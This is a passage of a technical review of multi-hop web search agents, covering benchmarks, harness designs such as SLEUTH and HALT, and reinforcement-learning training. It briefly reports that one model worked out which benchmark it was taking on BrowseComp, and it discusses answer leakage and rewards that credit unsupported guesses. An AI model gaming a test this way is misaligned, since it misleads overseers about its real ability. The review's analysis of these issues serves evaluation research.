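In BrowseComp, an agent has done most of the work once it finds the right page. In *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the answer usually isn't on any page. Each of its 100 tasks is a 64-cell grid, with eight questions about each of eight companies or similar subjects. One question asks for a published figure, four require a calculation from several figures, two ask about hypothetical or future situations, and the eighth tests what the agent does when sources disagree or no reliable source exists. If the correct entry is "not available", any precise number scores zero. Each reference answer comes with a record of its sources, how official they are, and whether they agree.

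GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8%. GPT-5.5 made one of its errors after a successful search. The question asked for the gross profit per vehicle of the Chinese carmaker BYD. The right calculation multiplies the car business's revenue (602 billion yuan) by its profit margin (20.2%) and divides by 4.27 million vehicles, giving about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan. With these figures the result is 29% too high, although Xie and colleagues describe it as 34% too low.

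Two people classified 500 failed cells. Only 12–14% of failures came from not finding an available source. Among the four best models, the most common problem was a faulty calculation (31%), and among the other five it was giving a precise figure when the evidence supported none (38%). Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck.

The bottleneck depends on the kind of question, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with BrowseComp-Plus, where supplying the documents removed most of GPT-4.1's errors. BrowseComp's questions give many clues to one hard-to-find fact, whereas DeepWeb-Bench names the companies and asks for figures that the agent must work out. Xie and colleagues may still be overstating their case. On cells that asked only for a published figure, the nine models averaged 33%, just five to seven points above the other kinds of cell. That average should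 be much higher if finding and reading sources were close to solved. Time may also have lowered the scores, since an agent had 30 minutes and 200 tool calls for all 64 cells, and blank cells scored zero.

### Current scores and what they depend on

BrowseComp scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, the highest score on Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a leaderboard of published results, was 68.9% for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product with its own browsing tools. GPT-5 had 54.9%. CodingFleet, a model comparison website, lists 90.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro, part of a model family that OpenAI released in April 2026. That figure comes from OpenAI, and the listing does not specify the harness. It is probably no longer the highest score, since OpenAI's launch page for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as state of the art in browsing.

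A model that scores 90% on BrowseComp misses about 127 of its 1,266 questions, and some of those are faulty, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models well. The top score on DeepWeb-Bench was still well below the maximum in May 2026, but the model that achieved it is now several months old.

A score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness, meaning the tools and software the model ran with. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiments, a better search tool more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, and adding a tool for opening whole documents raised it from 35% to 44%. The effect was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, where Claude Opus 5 scored roughly 30% by itself and 100% after NVIDIA added memory and tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. DeepWeb-Bench gave every model the same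 search tools but ran GPT-5.5 in Codex and the other eight in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the 1.5-point gap between first and second place may not be due to the models.

The grading model can also vary. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check answers against the reference, while *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes an official procedure that uses Qwen3-32B. DeepWeb-Bench uses GPT-5.5, which is also the top-scoring model on the benchmark. Its grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 200 cells, but that does not rule out a small bias toward its own answers.

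### Leaked answers

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers before. Trivedi and colleagues normally kept any single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set out of the test set. When they split the questions at random instead, the F1 score of a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question rose from 3 to 70, presumably because it had learned which paragraphs tend to contain answers.

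Language models train on so much text that nobody can divide it this carefully. Testing models without tools partly checks whether they are answering from memory. No model scored above 8.1% on FinHopper without tools, so few of the answers came from memory alone. The test can miss answers that a model recalls only after seeing a search result, and it has to be repeated for new models because FinHopper's answers are now public.

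On the live web, an agent can also copy the answer from a page that discusses the benchmark, or work out which test it is taking, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. A fixed collection of documents keeps out pages published later, but it doesn't stop a model from answering from what it learned in training.

### What a final answer hides

Even without leaks, a correct answer does not prove that the steps were correct. Wu and colleagues present a five-hop run as a success, though its first hop appears to contain a mistake. That hop asks for the date of the third release of eurozone inflation figures in 2023. The agent's database had no release dates for the March and April figures, so the agent counted the June release as the third. The release dates for other months suggest that the third release was in April. The mistake did not affect the answer because the next hop used only the quarter,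 and April and June are in the same quarter.

Scoring the steps catches some of these cases, but FinHopper scores steps only when the final answer is wrong, so this run would still have received full marks. The benchmark's partial credit also depends on what the agent includes in its response, so an agent that found four facts but reported only its wrong conclusion gets no credit for them.

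## Experiments comparing ways to organise the loop

Researchers compare harnesses by keeping the model fixed and changing its instructions, memory or stopping rule. Many of these experiments start from three designs that appeared in 2022.

### Self-Ask, IRCoT and ReAct

In Self-Ask, by Press and colleagues, the model splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in turn. For the Norwick question, it might write "Who was the curator of the Norwick Trials?", search until it can answer "Dagny Hollman", and then write "Which organization did Dagny Hollman found?"

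IRCoT, from Trivedi and colleagues' paper on interleaving retrieval with reasoning, searches with statements, whereas Self-Ask searches with questions. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, the harness uses it as the search query, and the model writes its next sentence with the new passages in its context. The cycle ends when a sentence gives an answer.

ReAct alternates thoughts and tool calls but doesn't prescribe what the thoughts contain. Yao and colleagues taught the procedure by writing complete example runs into the prompt, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, a benchmark where the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They deliberately made the search tool weak. It returned the first five sentences of a page if the agent gave the right title, and otherwise a list of five similar titles.

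For comparison, Yao and colleagues cut the same examples down to only the tool calls, only the reasoning, or only the answers. They ran every version on Google's PaLM-540B. The HotpotQA column below gives exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference apart from details such as capitalisation.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
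| Reasoning only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Tool calls only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the 21-answer vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The 21-answer vote, then ReAct if no answer gets half | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to tool calls raised scores by about two points on each benchmark. On HotpotQA, ReAct still scored slightly lower than the same model answering from memory. Combining the two methods worked best, probably because they fail on different questions.

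Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. However, reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that found nothing useful. In both methods' remaining failures, the answer was right but didn't match the reference wording.

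The 0% comes from only about 50 failures, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. These percentages are also shares of failures, and both methods failed on more than 70% of questions. As a share of all questions, reasoning alone reached a wrong answer by inventing information about 40% of the time, while ReAct failed through a reasoning error about 34% of the time. Adding search largely replaced invented information with reasoning errors. In one frequent ReAct error, the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

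The ReAct format also needed a capable model. With two smaller versions of PaLM, it was the worst of four prompting methods, and it became the best only after the models were trained on 3,000 successful runs.

### Do the thoughts matter?

Yao and colleagues reported larger gains on two benchmarks that involve acting rather than answering questions. In AlfWorld, a text game, the agent does household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. In WebShop, it looks for products in a simulated online shop. Adding thoughts raised PaLM's success rate from 45% to 71% in AlfWorld and from 30% to 40% in WebShop.

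Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, repeated these experiments with newer models and altered the examples in the prompt. One version put all the thoughts at the start of each example instead of between the actions. Another replaced the useful thoughts with the placebo "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." A third used examples of a different type of household task from the one the agent had to do. The table gives success rates in AlfWorld.

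| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo | Other task's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating examples that closely resembled the task. The last column supports this well, since success collapsed for every model even though the household tasks share most of their actions. The evidence that the content of the thoughts doesn't matter is weaker. The placebo cut Claude's success rate by almost half, and the GPT-4 and Claude figures come from only 60 tasks, so their margin of error is about 13 points either way. The WebShop results don't help decide the question, because no model got above 8% with any prompt.

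The critique applies only partly to question answering. Bhambri and colleagues ran no question-answering tests, and they note that putting the thoughts first is possible only because AlfWorld does not change during the task. A Norwick agent could write "find the curator, then find what the curator founded" at the start, but it can't write "search for Dagny Hollman" until it has read the delegation record. The dependence on examples is more worrying, because the ReAct prompt for HotpotQA also used examples from the same benchmark. This concern applies less to current agents, which often get written instructions without worked examples.

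A more recent test did find a benefit from thoughts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) removed the "think" tool, a private scratchpad, from an agent that solves visual puzzles. The agent then solved 51.75% of puzzles within two attempts, down from 57.5%, while the cost fell by 32%. The rest of the harness mattered more, since a single model call with step-by-step reasoning solved 30%. The experiment can't show whether the scratchpad helped because of its format or because the model wrote more before acting.

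### Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

After an agent acts on a thought, the harness can keep the thought in the context or delete it. Keeping every thought means the model has more tokens to process at each later step, but deleting a thought may remove a conclusion that appears nowhere else.

*DeepTool* (2026) compared keeping and discarding earlier reasoning in an agent that solves problems with tools, and keeping it gave better results on all seven benchmarks. In conversations without tools, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average result on three of four tasks and raised it on the fourth. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent in a tool loop is still working on the same problem several calls later, while in a conversation the other person's reply may make the old plan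 obsolete.

A harness can also delete selectively. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, removed the most predictable parts of the reasoning and left all tool calls and observations in place. After each step, a program splits the new reasoning into blocks at the blank lines. A second, smaller language model then reads the run so far and calculates how uncertain it is about each token. If it gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

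$$h = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.08 bits when one of the two has a 99% chance. A block's score is the average entropy over its tokens. The program deletes the lowest-scoring 80% of blocks, on the assumption that text a small model could have predicted adds little.

On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read 25.5% fewer input tokens. The gain in reward is small, so the token saving is the firmer result. The saving does not always grow with the amount deleted, because each deletion changes what the agent does next. For example, deleting all the reasoning did not always give the shortest runs, because the agent sometimes had to work things out again.

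Wang, Luo and colleagues also found that the agent later redid or extended its reasoning in 67.3% of cases when the conclusion existed only in that reasoning, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion was also in a file, a piece of code or a tool's output. In a separate test, clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code did not change the final score.

None of these were multi-hop search questions, but the Norwick case suggests which lost thoughts would be dangerous. An agent can safely lose the thought "Hollman was the curator", because that fact is still in the delegation record. Losing the conclusion that Hollman's new organization must be Cobalt Laboratories would be riskier, because the agent has to infer it from two documents and it appears in neither.

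### SLEUTH: facts, hypotheses and open questions

Instead of choosing which thoughts to keep, an agent can rewrite the important ones at every step. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, does this with SLEUTH, a set of instructions that makes an agent maintain a structured summary of its investigation. Liu argues that agents do worse on longer chains because early findings get buried under later search results.

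The summary has three parts. Confirmed facts are statements from tool results, each with its source. Active hypotheses are possible answers, each with a confidence level and references to the facts for and against it. Open questions are the remaining uncertainties, each with a priority and a proposed search. Halfway through the Norwick question, the summary might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
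|---|---|
| Confirmed fact 1 | Dagny Hollman served as curator (source: delegation record) |
| Confirmed fact 2 | Ilsa Kalvane sat on the organizing committee (source: committee record) |
| Hypothesis 1 | An organization that Hollman founded; medium confidence; fact 1 supports it |
| Hypothesis 2 | Meridian Analytics; low confidence; fact 1 contradicts it |
| Open question 1 | What did Hollman found? Search "Dagny Hollman biography"; high priority |

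After every tool call, the agent writes out the whole summary again in four steps. It adds any new facts, adjusts the confidence of each hypothesis, removes the questions it has answered and adds new ones, and then carries out the search attached to the most important open question. If $F_t$ is the set of confirmed facts after step $t$, the rule for facts is

$$F_t \supseteq F_{t-1}$$

which means that facts can be added but never removed. Hypotheses can rise, fall or disappear.

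To stop the agent from searching forever, the harness also sends it a message to answer from what it already has. It sends the message when the agent reaches turn 14 of 20 (70% of its budget) and has at least two confirmed facts. It does this even if questions are still open, because answering one question in a multi-hop problem usually raises the next. When Liu changed the harness to wait until no questions were open, it almost never sent the message, and accuracy fell by about four points.

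Liu tested SLEUTH on Claude Sonnet 4.6 against new versions of the 2022 designs, written as short instructions rather than run from the original programs. All the agents used the same tools. Each question came with 10 or 20 paragraphs, and a search returned the three that shared the most words with the query. The table gives exact-match scores on HotpotQA and on MuSiQue questions of two to four hops. The middle rows are simplified versions of SLEUTH, except the free-form notes row, which is ReAct with an unstructured scratchpad.

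| Design | HotpotQA | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Ask | 58.8 | 51.8 | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| IRCoT | 56.8 | 52.6 | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| ReAct | 60.2 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Free-form notes | 57.6 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 41.7 |
| Facts only | 62.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 49.9 |
| Facts and questions | 60.9 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 47.7 |
| Facts and hypotheses | 62.6 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 48.9 |
| SLEUTH | 66.1 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 53.1 |

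The 2022 designs scored within four points of one another on each set of questions, so choosing between sub-questions, statements and free thoughts made little difference with a modern model. Free-form notes didn't help either. Most of SLEUTH's gain came from the list of facts with sources. Adding only hypotheses or only questions to that list didn't improve four-hop accuracy, but adding both raised it by 3.2 points. That is only 13 of the 405 four-hop questions, although the full version also scored highest on every other set.

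Liu describes SLEUTH's advantage as growing with difficulty. On MuSiQue, this holds for F1, which gives partial credit. SLEUTH's F1 lead over ReAct rises from 6.6 points at two hops to 8.0 at three and 11.9 at four. Its lead in exact match doesn't grow, at 11.9 points for two hops and 11.1 for four. Part of the reason is that SLEUTH tells the agent to copy its answer word for word from a confirmed fact, while ReAct more often lost credit at two hops for wrapping the right answer in extra words (13.3% of questions, against 8.1% for SLEUTH).

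In Liu's four-hop example, an agent must find who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the home state of the performer of *Mingus Plays Piano*. SLEUTH and the ReAct agent both found all four necessary paragraphs. SLEUTH recorded Charles Mingus, Arizona and Phoenix in turn and answered "Mario Andretti" on turn 11. The ReAct agent searched again for Mingus's biography and Arizona's largest city after it had already established them. It opened the article about the race several times without identifying the winner, and ran out of turns.

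Structure helped a second model, GLM-5, only when the harness enforced it. With the same instructions, GLM-5 maintained the summary on about 15% of turns and answered 29.9% of four-hop questions correctly, compared with 37.8% with ReAct. Liu then rewrote the prompt for GLM-5 and had the harness reject any response without a proper summary. The model complied on 99% of turns and its score rose to 48.9%, higher than Sonnet's with ReAct. Liu takes this as evidence that organisation matters more than raw ability, but the comparison isn't quite even because Liu didn't rewrite the ReAct prompt for GLM-5.

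### Why SLEUTH needed a deadline

Without the message at turn 14, SLEUTH ran out of turns on 24.7% of four-hop questions, compared with 17.8% for ReAct, apparently because carefully tracking what was still uncertain gave the agent more reasons to keep checking. When SLEUTH did answer, it was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ReAct.

The message reduced timeouts to 11.1% and raised overall accuracy from 49.1% to 53.1%. Sending it at turn 10 gave 52.8%, so its exact timing mattered little. The same message changed a ReAct agent's score by only 0.2 points. Liu attributes this to ReAct having no organised evidence to answer from.

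Liu also reports that the right answer appeared in the agent's history in 92% of the timed-out runs, and concludes that agents find the answer but fail to commit to it. On 405 questions, the message cut timeouts from about 100 to 45 but added only 16 right answers, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong. If the agents had known the answer in nearly all of the runs that no longer timed out, the gain should have been much closer to 55. With only 20 paragraphs per question, an agent may well have read the paragraph containing the answer without recognising it.

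Other stopping rules did worse than having no rule. Letting the agent answer once it had marked all its sub-questions as resolved gave 47.2%. Forbidding it to reopen earlier conclusions gave 45.7%, because it then kept wrong intermediate answers even when it found contrary evidence.

### What happens when a confirmed fact is false

The facts SLEUTH records have a milder form of this problem, because the agent can never withdraw one. Liu defends the rule by arguing that agents lost good evidence far more often than they recorded bad evidence. In 96% of the wrong answers to four-hop questions, the agent had retrieved at least three-quarters of the supporting paragraphs.

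However, even a true fact can mislead the agent. One question asks for a city bordering the place where a certain person went to work during the gold rush. The agent correctly confirmed that Samuel Brannan worked in San Francisco at the time, and went on to neighbouring Daly City. The intended place was Sacramento, which Brannan founded, and the reference answer is Rio Linda. Once the agent had confirmed San Francisco, it never looked at Sacramento.

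A false source, such as the invented yearbook that names Kalvane as curator, would be worse. If the agent reads the yearbook first, it records "Kalvane served as curator" as a confirmed fact, although it has confirmed only that the yearbook contains the claim. When it later opens the delegation record, it has to add the fact that Hollman was curator and keep the one about Kalvane. It can still reach the right answer, because each hypothesis can list facts that contradict it. But SLEUTH has no step for deciding which of the two facts is wrong, and at turn 14 the harness instructs the agent to stop searching.

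Liu acknowledges that the experiments contain no contradictory sources and suggests three untested ways to handle them: a confidence level for each fact, a check for conflicts between facts, and a preference for newer sources when facts change over time. SLEUTH's results are therefore evidence about keeping track of reliable documents, but provide little evidence of how it would perform on the open web.

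### A separate check on whether the evidence is complete

An agent may misjudge whether it has resolved its own sub-questions. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses a second model to check instead. It starts with a list of claims, one for each hop, that the evidence must support. For the Norwick question, one claim might be that a particular person curated the Trials and another that this person founded an organization. After each search, the second model compares every claim with the new sentences and labels the claim as matched, partly matched or unmatched. The agent stops searching once every claim is matched.

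Roh and Han added HALT to Self-Ask agents built on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agents could make up to eight searches per question, and searched only the paragraphs supplied with it. The 3-billion-parameter model rarely stopped on its own and used all eight searches on 78–88% of questions. When the claims came from the benchmark's annotations of supporting facts, HALT cut the number of searches by 45% on HotpotQA and 20% on MuSiQue, and accuracy changed by less than one point.

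A real user's question doesn't come with such notes, and when a model wrote the claims from the question alone, the savings shrank to 18% on HotpotQA and 2% on MuSiQue. Writing claims in advance is a basic difficulty with longer chains, because it's hard to say what the third hop should establish before knowing the result of the second. HALT fixes its claims before the search begins, and Roh and Han leave updating them during the search to future work.

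The 7-billion-parameter model had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions it did so before HALT had found evidence for every hop. When Roh and Han made the agent continue in these cases, exact match on the 511 affected HotpotQA questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Across all questions, the gain was 8.2 points on HotpotQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue. The gain was almost as large when the claims were written from the question alone.

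Most of that improvement came from searching more, and HALT's choice of when to stop added little. Letting the same runs continue to the limit of eight searches gave 31.1%, 1.2 points lower than with HALT. HALT's contribution was to identify the runs that had stopped too early.

Sonnet with SLEUTH and the 3-billion-parameter model searched too long, while the 7-billion-parameter model gave up too soon, so a stopping rule that helps one agent can hurt another. Roh and Han have not tested larger models.

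When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia, HALT found full evidence for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. The agent answered 39.1% of those correctly, compared with 10.9% overall. HALT saved almost no searches in this setting, but it could help users identify which answers deserve more trust. However, it checks only whether a sentence supports a claim, not whether the sentence is true, so the false yearbook entry could count as a match.

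### Dividing the work between agents

In *Harness-Search*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) use one agent to search, another to keep evidence and a third to decide when to stop, all running on the same model. They argue that a single agent with a long history tends to repeat familiar searches, forget useful documents and stop too soon.

The first agent chooses the next action. The second controls the memory, which includes every document found, a shorter list of evidence for the answer, and a record of which lines of search have failed. After five searches, the first agent must propose changes to the evidence list and then either change direction or ask to stop. A request to stop goes to the third agent, the auditor, which tries to write an answer from the listed evidence alone. If something is missing, the auditor names the gap and sends the first agent back to search in a new direction.

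The main measure was recall, the share of the relevant documents that made the final list. Harness-Search reached 57.8% on BrowseComp-Plus with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 29.9% for the best competing harness. To find out where the gain came from, Wang, Ji and colleagues removed or merged parts of the system.

| Version | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Harness-Search | 57.8 |
| Without the memory agent | 44.7 |
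| Without the auditor | 52.1 |
| One agent with the same kind of tools | 54.4 |
| One agent told to play all three roles | 55.4 |

The memory agent made the biggest difference, which fits SLEUTH, where a list of sourced facts accounted for most of the gain. Three agents scored only 2.5 points higher than a single agent with instructions for all three roles, with an error range of 0.3 to 4.6 points. Nearly all of the lead over competing harnesses therefore comes from the tools, memory and rules, which a single agent can also use.

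The auditor had mixed results. It refused 2,944 requests to stop, but in 1,277 of these cases the agent had already retrieved every document that directly supports the answer. In the other 1,667, further searching found at least one missing document only 347 times, or about one time in five.

The gains were also smaller for answers than for documents. Harness-Search beat the best competing harness by 0.9 points of exact match on HotpotQA, 7.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (another set of multi-hop questions) and 2.0 on MuSiQue. The recall tests used different questions, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but a better collection of evidence doesn't guarantee a similar improvement in answers.

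### When a fixed pipeline beats a free loop

SLEUTH, HALT and Harness-Search all restrict ReAct's free loop. A designer can also remove the loop and let the model fill in one step of a fixed procedure. Narasimhan (2026) tested this in *Less Is More* on questions about code, such as how a user's input reaches a database. The code-analysis program Joern can answer such questions, but only if they are written in its query language.

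Narasimhan compared three ways of using a language model to analyse code. In the first, the model wrote a Joern query itself. In the second, it filled in a form with fields such as the type of query and the start and end of the data's path, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query. In the third, it worked as a ReAct-style agent with five analysis tools and up to ten steps.

With Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, the form gave the right result in 58.3% of trials, the direct query in 43.3% and the agent in 25.0%. The agent used on average eight times as many tokens as the form and solved no task that the form failed. Sometimes it picked a tool that returned a long list of partly relevant results and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. In other runs it kept exploring until it ran out of steps, or found the right result but garbled it in the final answer.

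The size of the gap is uncertain because the experiment used only 20 tasks, each with three repetitions, and the scoring put the agent at a disadvantage. A program scored the other two designs by comparing one Joern output with another, whereas the agent's written answer had to match Joern's output. When partial matches were accepted, the agent scored 35.0%, still well behind.

The form also had the advantage that Narasimhan wrote the program behind it to cover every task in the test, so the model only had to supply the details. No multi-hop search system can count on having its steps worked out in advance. The same approach could partly work for questions like the Norwick one if they all had the same shape, with one slot each for the event, the curator and the organization. A fixed pipeline with those slots would fail if the chain branched, or if the first search returned a committee instead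 of a curator and the agent needed an unplanned step. Narasimhan accepts this limit and recommends the fixed design only for formal domains where the route from question to answer is known in advance.

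## Experiments in training agents to search

The designs in the previous section change the program around the model, whereas training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the parameters slightly to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a search agent, those choices include whether to search, what to search for and when to answer. Developers must supply questions with answers that a program can check, but they don't have to write examples of good searches.

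### Search-R1

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a single-hop benchmark. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model attempts a batch of questions. Whenever it writes a query between two agreed markers, the harness searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the context. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on actions.
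2. A program compares the final answer with the reference answer. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The program marks which tokens the model wrote and which came from Wikipedia.
4. The program adjusts the parameters, using only the tokens that the model wrote.

The goal of the training is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(q,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid q;\mathcal{R})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q;\mathcal{R})\big]$$

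$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q$ for the question, $y$ for the whole run and $\mathcal{R}$ for the search engine. The first term is the average reward $r$ over questions and sampled runs. The second term subtracts a penalty when the model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ drift from those of a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift, and $\beta$ scales the penalty.

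The program can't compute the best parameters directly, so it improves them a little at a time. For a single run, with $t$ now counting tokens, it tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the run went than expected, so training makes the token more likely when $A_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Clipping limits how much the model can change in one round. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token in a successful run by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. The mask $I_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones.

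Without the mask, training would also push the model to imitate whatever Wikipedia text appeared in successful runs. The mask raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1%, and its score on MuSiQue from 10.8% to 19.6%.

Jin and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the advantage. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of runs on the same question and compares each run's reward $R_i$ with the others:

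$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its rewards collapsed when training ran too long. It still scored about one point higher in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, PPO scored eight points higher and produced the best model, shown in the last row of the table below. The table gives exact-match percentages for the 7-billion-parameter models.

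| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, untrained | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| No search, reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| One search, untrained | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT, untrained | 13.3 | 7.2 | 23.9 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

The model also learned to search more often, although the reward included no term for searching. Its responses became shorter over the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler words, then longer as it made more searches.

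The smaller model's results show that averages can hide a lack of progress on multi-hop questions. Trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 beat a single search without training by about six points on the simpler questions of Natural Questions (40.6% against 34.8%), but had almost no lead on the multi-hop questions of MuSiQue (4.9% against 4.7%). Search-R1 scored 10.3% on MuSiQue when trained from the instruction-tuned version.

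### Why the final answer says little about each search

Working out which steps deserve the credit for a result is known as credit assignment, and it gets harder as runs get longer. Take the three-hop MuSiQue question about the performer of *III*, which leads from Stanton Moore to New Orleans to the battle that started on 14 December 1814. Suppose an agent makes these four invented runs:

| Run | First search | Second search | Third search | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
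|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds Moore | Finds New Orleans | Finds the start date | 14 December 1814 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Finds Moore | Finds Moore's other albums | Finds New Orleans | 14 December 1814, from memory | 1 | +1 |
| C | Finds Moore | Finds New Orleans | Finds the date of the main battle | 8 January 1815 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Finds another album called *III* | Finds the wrong birthplace | Finds nothing useful | None | 0 | −1 |

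GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so it makes the wasted search in run B more likely and the two good searches in run C less likely. The first search is identical in all three runs, but it counts as a success in A and B and as a failure in C.

The errors shrink when the program averages over many runs. Suppose the agent makes a good first search half the time. A good search leads to the right answer 30% of the time, and a bad one never does, so the average reward is 0.15. Without the division by the standard deviation, a good first search gets an advantage of +0.85 in 30% of cases and −0.15 in the other 70%. Its average advantage is +0.15, so training favours the good search in the long run, even though 70% of the runs that start with one push the wrong way.

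Harder questions need even more runs, because successes are rarer. If every run in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the question. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each run, all the runs fail in about 74% of groups of six.

In Run B, the agent got the full reward without ever finding the date, so training strengthens the habit of answering without evidence. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a lucky correct answer as for a supported one. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) identifies runs like B by checking whether any search result contained the reference answer and whether the agent's answer was right.

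*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) reports an experiment with a team of search agents that normally earn a reward after each turn for any improvement in the answer. Replacing these rewards with a single one at the end lowered scores by 3.91% on single-hop benchmarks and 15.23% on multi-hop ones. The effect may be smaller for a single agent, since a team's shared reward also has to cover several agents' work.

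### Giving credit to individual searches

One remedy is to measure how much each search helped. *LOTAPO* (2026) removes one search and its results from a finished run, then measures how much the model's probability of the reference answer drops. The bigger the drop, the more credit the search gets. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) scores searches by how much the retrieved documents raise the likelihood of the reference answer. It leaves the agent's thoughts and queries out of the calculation, so an agent can't earn credit by writing down a confident guess.

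These measures may undervalue the early hops. In run A, deleting the search that found Stanton Moore might change little, because his name is still in the next query. Scoring documents in the order they arrive has a different weakness, because a page about Moore may do little to make "14 December 1814" more likely until the agent has found the link to New Orleans. StepSearch, which the same paper describes, avoids the problem by rewarding the agent for finding gold documents, but someone has to label those documents first.

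Rewarding intermediate steps doesn't always help much. An earlier study cited in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) found only limited gains from rewarding intermediate retrieval. A separate 2026 paper with the same main title notes that none of the step-reward methods it reviews had been tested on questions like BrowseComp's, which can take dozens of steps.

### SIGHT: branching at useful search results

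Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, use a similar measure to decide which runs to explore further. If $H$ is the history before a search result $o$ arrives and $y^*$ is the reference answer, the result's information gain is

$$\log P(y^* \mid H, o) - \log P(y^* \mid H)$$

With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.5 means that the result made the reference answer about 65% more likely. Above that threshold, the program copies the run and continues the copy separately, with a hint to answer if the evidence is sufficient and otherwise to look at another part of the question. If the gain is below zero, the agent gets a hint to work out what is missing and search for it. It gets a third hint when it repeats a query.

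The program can calculate the gain only during training, because the calculation requires the reference answer. Zhong and colleagues exclude both the hints and retrieved text from the update, so that the model learns to do what the hints advise without being given them.

Information gain affects which runs the model learns from, but not the reward. An agent earns the F1 score of its answer, plus 0.1 if it searched and the answer was at least partly right. After each search, it must write down the relevant evidence. If its answer is entirely wrong, it still earns 0.2 when those notes contain the reference answer.

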